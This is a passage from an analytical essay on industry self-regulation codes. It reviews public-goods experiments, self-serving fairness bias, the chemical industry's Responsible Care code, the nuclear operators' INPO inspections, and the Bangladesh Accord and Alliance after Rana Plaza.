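- Exemptions should be rare where one firm's failure would ruin the benefit for all, and where a believable law awaits unless every firm joins.
- Where detection and penalties are weak, duties should be shallow and compliance high. If the duties are demanding, breaches should be common and hard to see.
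- Firms should use a free escape clause routinely and a costly one only in unusual circumstances.

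## Experiments in which groups write their own rules

In the five-firm model, a drafter can exempt itself and the other four firms will still sign, because each gains 1 by signing and nothing otherwise. Economists have tested whether people accept such terms, mostly with a public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among the players, including any who put in nothing. This puts the players in the same prisoner's dilemma as the five firms.

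### Voting down a partial agreement

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let groups of four create a body that would make its own members contribute all their points to a shared pot. In Amsterdam, 88 people played this version for 20 rounds in fixed groups, and 76 others played without any such body. Each round, every player got 20 points and said whether they were willing to join. The volunteers then learned how many of them there were and voted on whether to create the body. It formed for that round only if all of them approved, in which case it cost its members 2 points in total and put each member's 20 points into the pot. Players who hadn't volunteered could still choose how much to contribute.

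Each point in the pot paid every player 0.4 points in half the groups and 0.65 in the other half. The payoffs below assume that outsiders give nothing. "Approved" is how often the volunteers approved the body in a vote.

| Volunteers | Member / outsider gets (return 0.4) | Approved | Member / outsider gets (return 0.65) | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.5 / – | 69% | 51.5 / – | 91% |
| 3 | 23.3 / 44 | 23% | 38.3 / 59 | 37% |
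| 2 | 15 / 36 | 3% | 25 / 46 | 38% |

If there is no body and nobody contributes, everyone keeps 20. The body is therefore worth having only if it has at least three members at the lower return, or two at the higher. If players are selfish, the theory predicts a body of exactly that minimum size, with everyone else outside, as in Barrett's result for treaties.

The players instead set up 95 bodies at the lower return, and 79 of these included all four players. At the higher return they set up 132, of which 90 included everyone. When only three players volunteered at the lower return, they turned the body down about three times in four, although each would have earned 23.3 points instead of 20 by accepting it. When the experimenters paid volunteers for accurate forecasts, the volunteers put the chance that all four would join at more than 60 percent on average, so they hadn't volunteered in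 the hope of a small body.

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unfairness, and the approval rates fit that explanation. A member of a three-player body ended up about 21 points behind the outsider at either return, but refusing meant giving up many more points at the higher return, and volunteers refused less often there. Because the same four people played together for 20 rounds, volunteers may instead have voted no to persuade the holdout to join in a later round, and either motive would produce the same vote.

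Volunteers who refused also gave up less than the table suggests, because players without a body still contributed something. They contributed 4.2 points on average at the lower return and 8.5 at the higher, which left each player with about 22.5 and 33.6 points. On those averages, three volunteers who refused to subsidize someone gave up only about 1 point each at the lower return and 5 at the higher.

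Even so, a drafter that exempts itself may lose the whole code, because the others may refuse to sign even if they would gain from it. But 42 of the 132 bodies at the higher return did leave somebody out, so refusal isn't certain. The four players were also identical, so none could justify staying out by pointing to a safer product or a higher cost. And everyone could see exactly how many players had stayed out, whereas most readers of a scope clause can't see how many parties it exempts.

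Groups contributed more overall when they could form a body. At the lower return, average contributions more than doubled, from 5.0 points to 10.6. At the higher return, they rose from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Members who set their own terms

A drafter who needs signatures can also weaken the duty for everyone. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm tested this in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2010) with 500 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player earned ten times the group's total contribution, minus the square of their own contribution. A selfish player contributes 5, and if all ten do so, each earns 475. If all ten contribute 50, each earns 2,500.

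In one version, players chose whether to join a coalition, and the rules then required each member to contribute the amount that was best for the coalition as a whole. This amount was 5 times the number of members, so three members would give 15 each. The predicted coalition size was three members, and the average was 3.5. A second version halved the required contribution. Because joining demanded less, the predicted size rose to six, but the average was 3.2. Total contributions were lower than in groups with no coalition.

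This counts against the idea that demanding little is an easy way to collect signatures. Having a say in the terms did attract members. In a third version, each member proposed a minimum contribution after learning how many had joined, and the lowest proposal bound them all. Coalitions grew to 5.1 members on average.

But having a say in the terms also let members avoid any obligation. A member who was unhappy with how many players had stayed out could propose a minimum of zero, so joining carried almost no risk. Larger coalitions tended to set minimums further below the level that would have been best for them, and 65 percent of contributions in this version were exactly at the minimum. Players were less likely to join after a round with a stricter minimum. A lowest-proposal rule treats members equally, since a reluctant member lowers the duty for everyone instead of exempting only itself,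 but it also tends to produce a broad and undemanding code.

When the experimenters put all ten players under the lowest-proposal rule without asking who wanted to join, contributions averaged 22.1, compared with 14.8 when membership was voluntary. In the last five rounds, the averages were 27.5 and 13.4. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2014), in *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, the published version of the study, conclude that the results confirm the theory's rather pessimistic view of voluntary coalitions. Changing how members vote doesn't seem to help. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compares unanimity, a qualified majority and a simple majority for setting the members' commitment, and finds no significant difference in overall welfare.

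### Unequal players choosing who pays

Real firms differ, and some may have a good claim to a lighter duty. Gallier, Kesternich and Sturm (2017), in *Voting for Burden Sharing Rules in Public Goods Games*, studied groups of three whose players started with 20, 30 and 40 units of laboratory money. Each unit put into a shared pot paid every player 0.6 units. Of the 363 students who took part, 180 first voted on how to divide the cost, with up to three rounds of voting to reach agreement. They could choose equal contributions, contributions in proportion to wealth, or contributions that would leave all three with equal payoffs. If a group gives 60 units in total, the three rules divide the cost as follows.

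| Rule | Poorest pays | Middle pays | Richest pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Proportional | 13.3 | 20 | 26.7 |
| Equal payoffs | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Players mostly voted for the rule that suited them. The poorest cast 71 percent of their votes for equal payoffs, and the richest cast half of theirs for equal contributions. The middle player is more interesting, because that player pays a third of the total under all three rules unless the total is very low or very high. Middle players gave 46 percent of their votes to equal payoffs, 42 percent to the proportional rule and only 12 percent to equal contributions. People with little at stake in the choice thus mostly wanted the richest player to pay more. (Above a total of 60, equal contributions also cost the middle player slightly more, which may explain part of this.)

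Most groups agreed on a rule: 28 of 29 when a majority was enough and 18 of 31 when the vote had to be unanimous. Of the 46 agreements, 28 equalized payoffs and only 5 required equal contributions. Under unanimity, the richest players made concessions. The share of their votes for equal contributions fell from 61 percent in the first round to 24 percent in the third, and most of them switched to the proportional rule.

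Together with the Amsterdam experiment, this suggests that people object when someone in the same position as themselves free-rides, but will accept asymmetric obligations when positions differ. Groups that failed to agree did worse than groups that had never had a vote, averaging 36.5 units a player against 44.0. Disappointment might explain the difference, but as Gallier and colleagues point out, so might the kind of player who ends up in a deadlocked group.

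### Students, small stakes and perfect enforcement

Participants in these three studies earned between about €11 and €24 on average. With so little money at stake, it's easy to turn down a point or two on principle. Executives who turn down a profitable code have to explain it to shareholders, which should make refusals rarer, although anger over longer-running rivalries could make them more common. A single outsider also stood out in the studies' groups of three, four or ten members, but might barely be noticed in an industry of fifty firms.

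Enforcement was perfect in the main Amsterdam experiment. Members' contributions were collected automatically, so nobody could join and then cheat. Kosfeld and colleagues ran an extra version with 52 subjects in which members could hold money back, but not secretly, and always paid a penalty for doing so. Players learned more slowly, but the results did not otherwise differ significantly. Dannenberg and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by McEvoy and others in which members could break their commitments and had to pay for an outside enforcer themselves. Contrary to theory, paying for enforcement lowered average contributions. This may be the most worrying of these results for industry codes, because their members usually pay for the inspections.

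Players in these experiments also didn't draft the wording of their rules. They could stay out only by declining to join, not by setting a threshold just above their own sales. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how firms react to open exemptions than to hidden ones. And because everyone who gained from the pot had a say in the rules, the experiments don't cover codes that firms agree among themselves at the public's expense.

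### How a drafter comes to think its own exemption fair

The rich players who voted for equal contributions may have been greedy, but they may also have sincerely thought that equal shares were fair. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment in which Messick and Sentis (1979) told some people that they had worked 10 hours at a task while someone else had worked 7, and told others the reverse. The 7-hour worker was paid $25. On average, those told they had worked 10 hours thought $35.24 was fair pay for themselves, while those told they had worked 7 thought the other person should get $30.29. Equal hourly pay would be $35.71, and $30.29 is about halfway between that and paying both workers the same, so each group could defend its figure with a respectable principle.

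*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on this bias and traces it to selective evaluation of information. The main experiment uses a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Two people read the same 27 pages of evidence, one as the injured plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Each predicts what a real judge awarded and says what settlement would be fair, and then they bargain. Delay costs both of them money. Plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions, so the gap wasn't just posturing.

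In a 1995 version, described step by step in Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), half of the pairs learned their roles before reading the evidence and half afterwards. Pairs who knew their roles first settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. When they combined the old and new data, the analysis leaned towards no effect. They nevertheless call the replication successful, which seems generous. They also found that knowing one's role made settlement less likely only because it changed how people weighed the legal arguments.

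The same process can produce an exemption in an industry code without bad faith. Suppose an engineer at Alder, the invented battery maker, drafts the clause that excuses models already on sale. The engineer knows those eight models' safety records in detail but has never waited months for a laboratory slot as a newcomer. The safety records therefore seem the stronger argument, and the clause seems fair. When the newcomers object, the engineer attributes their objection to self-interest, and is partly right. Early agreement is therefore more valuable than selfishness alone would suggest, since even well-meaning drafters judge a rule differently after learning which side of it they are on. The substitution test is also weaker when drafters apply it to themselves, because a sincere answer can still be wrong.

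Experience doesn't seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students at twelve American schools, note that earlier research found self-serving judgments of fairness among practising lawyers too. Babcock and Loewenstein also report a field study in Pennsylvania, in which researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards which other districts were a fair comparison for their own. Each side tended to choose districts that favoured it. As Autor points out, professional negotiators may have chosen those districts tactically, so the field study is weaker evidence of an honest bias than the laboratory work.

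Asking players to list the weaknesses in their own case was a simple and effective remedy in the lawsuit game. Babcock and colleagues had 98 business students play in pairs, and asked 23 of the 49 pairs to make this list before bargaining. Only 1 of the 23 failed to settle, compared with 9 of the other 26. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was about $4,700 in the pairs that made lists and $21,800 in the rest. The instructions also mentioned that people tend to overlook such weaknesses, so some students may have been responding to that statement. In earlier experiments, however, a warning alone had no effect. People who were told about the bias expected it in their opponent but thought they were immune.

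## Chemicals and nuclear power: two codes written by the industry

People tend to judge their own conduct leniently, so it matters a lot whether a code lets companies assess themselves. American chemical makers did so for about fifteen years under a code called Responsible Care, while American nuclear operators had their plants inspected by an institute they jointly own. Both industries wrote their rules after a disaster at one company had hurt all the others.

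### What the chemical makers promised

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop date the first version of Responsible Care, the industry's code, to the mid-1980s and count 45 countries with a version by 2000. The American version dates from October 1989.

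The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, developed, monitored and enforced the Responsible Care code (Prakash, 2000, *Responsible Care*). The association's board consists of executives from member companies. Locke warned against letting the people who make the rules also carry them out. Members had to adopt the code or leave the association, but membership was voluntary.

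The code's ten principles and more than a hundred management practices specified what firms should set up, but mostly not what they should achieve. The pollution section required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox note that a firm could comply by using less office paper. Each firm graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. According to an association booklet, companies "move at the pace that's right for them". In the terms of the battery example, the code combined discretionary wording with a duty nobody checked. Although it exempted no firm by name, it was most convenient for the firms with the most to clean up.

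Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how oversight tightened slowly. At first only a hired consultant knew how each firm was doing. In the mid-1990s the association offered an optional review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, but the reviewed company owned the report and decided who could read it. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice into effect, and it began giving one of its committees the names of firms that lagged behind. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and send them the ranking. Some firms reportedly resigned under this pressure. The association says it never expelled anyone.

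The code required firms to make their safety and environmental policies public, a duty outsiders could test by telephone. In 1992 an activist organization, the Public Interest Research Group, called 192 member facilities with nine questions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered all nine. When the group tried again in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information. The association approved compulsory outside certification in June 2002. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round.

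### Members' emissions

King and Lenox published their test of the code in 2000. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which American factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data cover 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. There were 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants.

They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of its kind:

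relative emissions = *E* − (*a* + *b*₁*s* + *b*₂*s*²).

Here *E* is the plant's weighted emissions and *s* is its size, measured by its workforce. The part in brackets is what a plant of that size would normally emit, and King and Lenox estimated it separately for each line of business and year. They put the results on a common scale and averaged them across each firm's plants.

On this scale, members improved by 0.045 a year less than non-members did, which is about a ninth of the typical spread in yearly changes. The difference loses statistical significance when the analysis compares each firm only with itself over time, partly because few firms joined or left. A second comparison uses total emissions, and I find—

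on balance—that it counts more heavily against the code. Before 1990, members and non-members cut their emissions at about the same rate. Afterwards the non-members' yearly cuts grew by about 11 percentage points and the members' by less than 2, and a similar gap remains when each firm serves as its own comparison. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped by directing public attention to the firms outside it. They also allow that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully at the start. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the members were improving, just no faster than anyone else.

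Firms choose whether to join, and their reasons for joining may also affect how much they pollute. King and Lenox had only partly solved this problem. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed it by looking for factors that make a company more likely to join but don't affect the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, meeting the code would take less extra work, so Dow would be more likely to join. Its Louisiana plant would then come under the code for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If the code works, plants like that one should pollute less than similar plants outside it.

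In the working paper, which covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership did not reduce pollution per employee, and several versions of the analysis showed toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rising by 7 to 9 percent. The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants and estimates that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year.

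The size of this effect depends on the method. In the working paper's unadjusted figures, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year and non-members' by only 2.6 percent, so the unfavorable result appears only after adjusting for differences between plants. The New Jersey argument also fails if Dow uses what it learned there to clean up Louisiana, which the researchers check for statistically. Both studies support the conclusion that membership failed to lower pollution, but the conclusion that it raised pollution is therefore less certain.

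### Members' accidents

Emissions data reveal little about accidents such as Bhopal. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, which firms must report to the federal workplace safety agency. Across 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. A second method, which pairs members' plants with similar plants outside the code, gives 0.66 per 100. Both estimates indicate that the code reduced accidents, though the first is more than four times the second.

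The same firms, with the same self-assessment and no expulsions, seem to have improved on accidents but not on emissions. Self-interest can explain the difference. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and gets into the news, while people downwind bear most of the harm from routine emissions. In the five-firm model, preventing accidents would be a restraint that nearly pays for itself. But the benefit of membership may not have lasted. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in accidents between members and non-members from 1995 to 2010, and suggest the rest of the industry may have caught up.

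### Who joins, and whether expulsion matters

King and Lenox also found that members tended to pollute more than other firms in the same line of business, and to work in more polluting lines of business. Economists call this adverse selection. A scheme that offers protection attracts those who most need it, as health insurance attracts the sick. Membership could protect a polluter in court, for instance, by showing that it had followed accepted practice.

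But the association imposed the code on firms that already belonged to it. Most of the dirty firms that were members in 1990 had presumably joined it as a lobby group, before the code existed. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence of whether the code attracted dirty firms. They too were dirtier than firms that stayed out, though by a smaller margin, and so were the firms that left. Adverse selection into the code probably happened, but less than the 1990 figures suggest.

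Members also tended to be larger and better known. King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which company names they recognized. Lenox describes big chemical specialists such as Dow and DuPont as leaders whose departure would probably have ended the program. He contrasts them with laggards, who joined but made little effort. Leaders could tolerate laggards because a damaged industry reputation would hurt them so much. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which followed firms for ten years, likewise concludes that firms stayed to preserve a useful institution. Small, clean companies had less reason to join, since membership could make them look like the polluters.

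If weak performers join for protection, a real threat of expulsion should deter them. Lenox and Jennifer Nash tested this in 2003 by comparing four trade associations' programs, using data on more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. In Lenox's summary, dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one program, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members, and the others had none. This fits the theory, but the number of firms makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The comparison is between only four programs, which also differed in industry and in their requirements for members.

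### Stricter rules for the distributors

Responsible Care required chemical makers to check on the distributors who handled their products, and the makers' contracts gave them free access to distributors' sites. Nash reports that the distributors grew tired of facing a different audit from every supplier. They had written their own code in 1991, and in 1998 they began requiring on-site inspection by an outside firm. Nine companies refused and lost their membership. The chemical makers' own review was still optional, and by July 2000 only about half of them had gone through it.

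This is the closest Responsible Care came to self-exemption. Distributors mostly store and transport chemicals, so their position differs somewhat from a manufacturer's. But running a chemical plant is hardly less dangerous, and the manufacturers' reason for auditing distributors, that a company's own word isn't enough, applied equally to themselves. Ford seems to have thought so too. In 1999 it and General Motors told their main suppliers to obtain certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The chemical association argued that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford insisted on an independent auditor.

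### After outside certification

The association told its critics that the program had changed. In October 2002, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* quoted an industry representative, Terry Yosie, who pointed to a modernized management system and a compulsory security program with outside verification. King later took some credit for the reform in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, citing a federal report according to which his research with Lenox played a direct role.

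So far, studies have found no clear benefit from certification. Li and colleagues compared members' accident records before and after 2005 with those of similar plants outside the program, 1,460 plants in all, and found no significant effect. The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic), used 1,136 plants and reached the same result. The 2014 paper had suggested that certification might still help with pollution, where the program had been failing, but it relied on preliminary results from an early draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The finished study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), found no discernible effect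 on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010.

The 2013 draft offers two likely reasons. First, auditors check that a company has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the standard sets no level of emissions that the company must reach. Second, government rules covered 13 percent of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent in 2002, so much of what auditors checked was already compulsory for everyone by the time audits began. These results therefore show that an independent auditor adds little to a duty that is vague or that the law already imposes, not that outside checks are useless.

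### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). All of them belong to INPO, which inspects them. They helped write its performance standards and they oversee it, so it is no more independent of its industry than the chemical association is. But no single company controls INPO, so its inspections are a third-party check on each member, though not on the industry as a whole.

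INPO's teams, which include staff on loan from other companies' plants, visit each site about every two years and watch people at work. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but it shows them to the chief executives at a yearly meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose companies could all be harmed by its problems. Reactor owners insure their property through a mutual company, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

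Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gave the first in-depth account of INPO and judged it a success. The title refers to what others call shared fate. An accident at any reactor could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each operator has a selfish interest in how well the others run their plants. The federal Price-Anderson Act also links them financially. If an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay through retrospective premiums. In a 2021 report to Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examined the possible burden of raising these premiums.

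INPO's methods were not enough at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, records that INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984 and called the problems longstanding. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the NRC charged no violation. That December, INPO found that the decline had continued. The NRC ordered both reactors to shut down on March 31, 1987. According to Three Mile Island Alert, INPO's president, Zack Pate, called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

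INPO had therefore identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown, which the chemical association could not have done with self-assessments. But two years of private criticism didn't fix it. The NRC had the power to act but was slow to use it, so the case doesn't show that a regulator alone would have done better.

### Why the two codes turned out differently

| | Chemical makers, 1989–2004 | Reactor operators |
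|---|---|---|
| Cost of another firm's accident | Lost reputation, new laws | Lost reputation, new laws, part of the bill |
| Firms in the code | 130 to 191, a minority of the industry | A few dozen, the whole industry |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak in the 1980s |
| Inspection | Optional from the mid-1990s | Compulsory |
| Regulator that acts on the code's findings | None | NRC |
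| Penalties in use | Peer pressure | Peer pressure, higher premiums, referral to the NRC |

The two codes differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which difference mattered. The distributors' code and each industry's history help narrow the possibilities.

Shared fate seems to be necessary but not sufficient. It was strong in nuclear power, but Peach Bottom still got worse. In chemicals it applied mainly to accidents, the area where the code apparently worked. King and Lenox argue that the chemical makers were protecting their common reputation, which excessive pollution harms only if people notice it. A trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think, but fishermen who share a lake can't restore its fish that way.

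A code can even weaken the shared risk that led firms to write it. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less once Responsible Care existed. This benefited the members, but it also meant that each had less to lose from another's carelessness and so less reason to demand inspections.

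The number of firms probably matters less than whether a firm can leave without serious consequences. The distributors' association expelled members even though it was large, with at least 120 distributors having gone through outside inspection by April 2000. A chemical maker could quit its association and go on selling chemicals, while a reactor operator that quit INPO would lose its property insurance and attract the NRC's attention.

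Competition isn't decisive either. Reactor operators in the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies, so they could share their methods without helping a rival. But distributors compete with one another and still accepted strict inspection. They also operate under the same antitrust law that, according to King and Lenox, limited how far the chemical association could punish its members. The law evidently allowed expulsion, though it may have ruled out fines.

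Distributors and reactor operators both faced outside parties that could seriously harm them. A distributor that failed inspection could lose its suppliers. An operator that ignored INPO could end up before the NRC, which Rees calls the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it shut. The chemical association had no comparable outside party to back its code. In *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for an Australian research council, Cunningham had already examined Responsible Care's collective-action problems and argued for giving outside parties a role.

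Penalties and a regulator able to act are therefore the best-supported explanation. Their effects are hard to separate because INPO's most serious penalty is a report to the regulator. Inspection also matters, because failures have to be detected before anyone can punish them.

### Doubts about the nuclear success

All of this assumes that INPO works, but outsiders can't check its grades. Plant staff may speak more freely to inspectors who won't publish what they hear, but this secrecy leaves the public relying on the industry's account of itself, as in the early years of Responsible Care. Universal membership also makes INPO's effect hard to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when almost every firm in an industry adopts a program at the same time, researchers have no outsiders to compare them with. American reactors have become more reliable since 1979, but the NRC also tightened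 its rules after Three Mile Island, and no study can cleanly separate INPO's effect from that of the stricter rules.

The regulator might also rely too much on a private inspector. After a legislator raised this concern, the GAO, Congress's auditor, examined in 1991 whether the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight. If it were, the operators would in effect be inspecting themselves with the government's approval.

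Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation who blogs about it, makes nearly the opposite complaint. He argues that INPO is too strict because its job is to prevent an enormous claim and nothing makes it weigh safety against cost. He says its chief executive's 36 pages of testimony to Congress in 2019 never mentioned cost or the harm from other sources of electricity. His argument has some force even for readers who don't share his views on radiation. Shared fate leads operators to prevent accidents that would hurt other operators, but gives them no reason to consider the people who breathe coal smoke because a reactor was too expensive to build.

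## Garment factory safety in Bangladesh: two codes with different authors

On April 24, 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of whom sewed clothes for foreign brands. Large cracks had appeared the day before. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but several thousand garment workers went back in, according to *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017). Auditors had visited two of the building's factories shortly before the collapse.

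Two codes meant to prevent another collapse appeared within three months. Trade unions and clothing brands wrote the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. A group of mainly North American retailers declined to sign it and wrote its own code, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Both ran for five years and dealt with the same hazards in the same industry. Both also put duties on factories that the brands didn't own, so neither is a clear case of self-exemption. They differ mostly in what the brands agreed to do themselves.

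### Who had a seat

The Accord grew out of a 2012 memorandum that only two companies, PVH and Tchibo, had signed. Clean Clothes Campaign, a labor rights network that took part in the talks, writes that Gap contributed to the memorandum's final wording and then refused to sign it, so Gap was not bound by the terms it had helped draft.

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) gave unions and companies up to three seats each on a steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labor agency. The committee appointed a chief inspector and was not allowed to interfere with the inspector's work without clear evidence of incompetence or wrongdoing. Factory owners, who had to carry out the repairs, got seats only on an advisory board.

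The Alliance's founding *Members Agreement* doesn't specify who sits on the board. New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights counted four brand representatives, four outside experts and an elected chair, in a comparison that Anupindi (2014) enclosed with a letter of advice to the University of Michigan. In *Questions and Answers on the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety*, written in about spring 2014, the Worker Rights Consortium, a labor rights group that took part in the Accord, lists executives of Walmart, Target, Gap and VF as board members, along with the head of the Bangladeshi factory owners' association. That would give industry five of the nine seats.

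The chair, Ellen Tauscher, was a former American under-secretary of state with no obvious stake in clothing. But the member companies elected the directors, as the press release *Alliance Membership Elects New Board of Directors and Board of Advisors Members* (2015) confirms, so the outsiders depended on the companies for their seats. The Alliance's account of its origins, in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Alliance for Bangladesh Workers Safety*, lists organized labor among the groups involved in drafting, but no union signed the final text.

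### The clauses side by side

| | Accord (2013 text) | Alliance (2013 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies and unions | Companies |
| Paying for repairs | Companies must agree terms with their main suppliers that make repairs affordable | Companies may offer loans, on terms they set |
| Yearly fee | Up to $500,000 | Up to $1 million |
| A factory that refuses repairs | Warnings, then loss of orders | Each company decides |
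| Leaving | Five-year commitment | Two-year minimum, with exit fees |
| Inspection reports | Public within six weeks | Open to members within five weeks, with monthly public updates |
| Workers' seats on the governing body | Equal to the companies' | None |
| Disputes | Committee vote, then binding arbitration | Internal procedure; members waive claims against each other |

The Alliance was stricter than the Accord in some respects. It promised safety training at every factory its members used, while the Accord required training only at factories making at least 30 percent of each company's Bangladeshi output. The Alliance's largest members also paid higher fees, and one that quit in its first year owed the rest of its five-year total of $5 million. But a company that stopped buying from Bangladesh owed only its first two years' dues, and the Alliance gave no public notice that the company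 had left. Leaving the country, the exit that would hurt Bangladeshi workers most, was therefore among the cheapest. Accord companies promised to keep up their orders from main suppliers for two years, though only if the business was "commercially viable" for them.

The Accord's repair clause is looser than its supporters sometimes suggest. A brand had to make sure that its main suppliers could afford repairs, but it could do this through prices, loans or donor money, without paying any bill directly. The fee cap limited what a brand paid towards inspections and administration, not what it might have to spend on repairs. The Worker Rights Consortium was baffled when a report from New York University's business school denied that the Accord obliged brands to help pay. The Accord clearly did impose an obligation, though a brand could meet it partly with donors' money. The Alliance's members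 had no such obligation, since their agreement made the loan program optional.

The Alliance also let its members rely on inspections they had already done, if these met its standard. By spring 2014 it claimed that 400 factories had been inspected. According to the Worker Rights Consortium, Walmart had done more than 200 of those inspections itself before the Alliance began work. This resembles the clause in the invented battery code that excused Alder's existing models, although here a committee of experts had to check the old inspections. Accord brands had also inspected more than 500 factories on their own, but the Accord didn't count these inspections and sent its own inspectors to each site.

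Alliance members would not accept a factory owner's word that a building was safe. But they remained the judges of their own conduct, much as the American chemical makers had, because each member promised only to avoid factories that it had itself "deemed to be unsafe".

### Taking a brand to arbitration

A union that thought a brand had broken the Accord could petition the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to arbitration, where privately appointed judges make a binding decision. A court in the brand's home country could enforce that decision under the New York Convention, a treaty on recognizing foreign arbitration awards. Brands joined the Accord voluntarily, but once they had joined, the people it was meant to protect could bring legal claims against them.

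Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used this procedure against two brands in 2016. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* explains that the cases concerned two of the brands' duties: to make suppliers finish repairs by the deadlines, and to agree terms that let suppliers afford the work. The first brand settled in December 2017 for an undisclosed sum, and the second in January 2018. IndustriALL reports that the second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, at most about $13,000 each, and another $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work in supply chains. The tribunal closed both cases in July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018).

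The settlement money shows that the arbitration clause worked, but it had limits. Because both brands settled, the tribunal never ruled on how much a brand must do to make repairs affordable. The brands' names stayed secret, so shoppers and investors couldn't punish them. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* acknowledges that the unions relied on free legal work from the firm Covington & Burling. Without such help, a right to arbitration is much less useful to a party that can't afford lawyers.

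Nobody could have brought such a case under the Alliance. The Members Agreement gives outsiders no rights, and members gave up their claims against one another. The Worker Rights Consortium says that the harshest penalty was expulsion and the loss of fees, and that the Alliance's managing director called it a "gentleman's" agreement. The Alliance nevertheless described itself as legally binding. This was true of the fees members owed it, but meant little for the duties that concerned workers.

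### What the two codes achieved

In early 2014 the Accord covered about 1,700 factories and the Alliance about 700, with more than 300 in both. Together they covered less than half of the country's garment factories.

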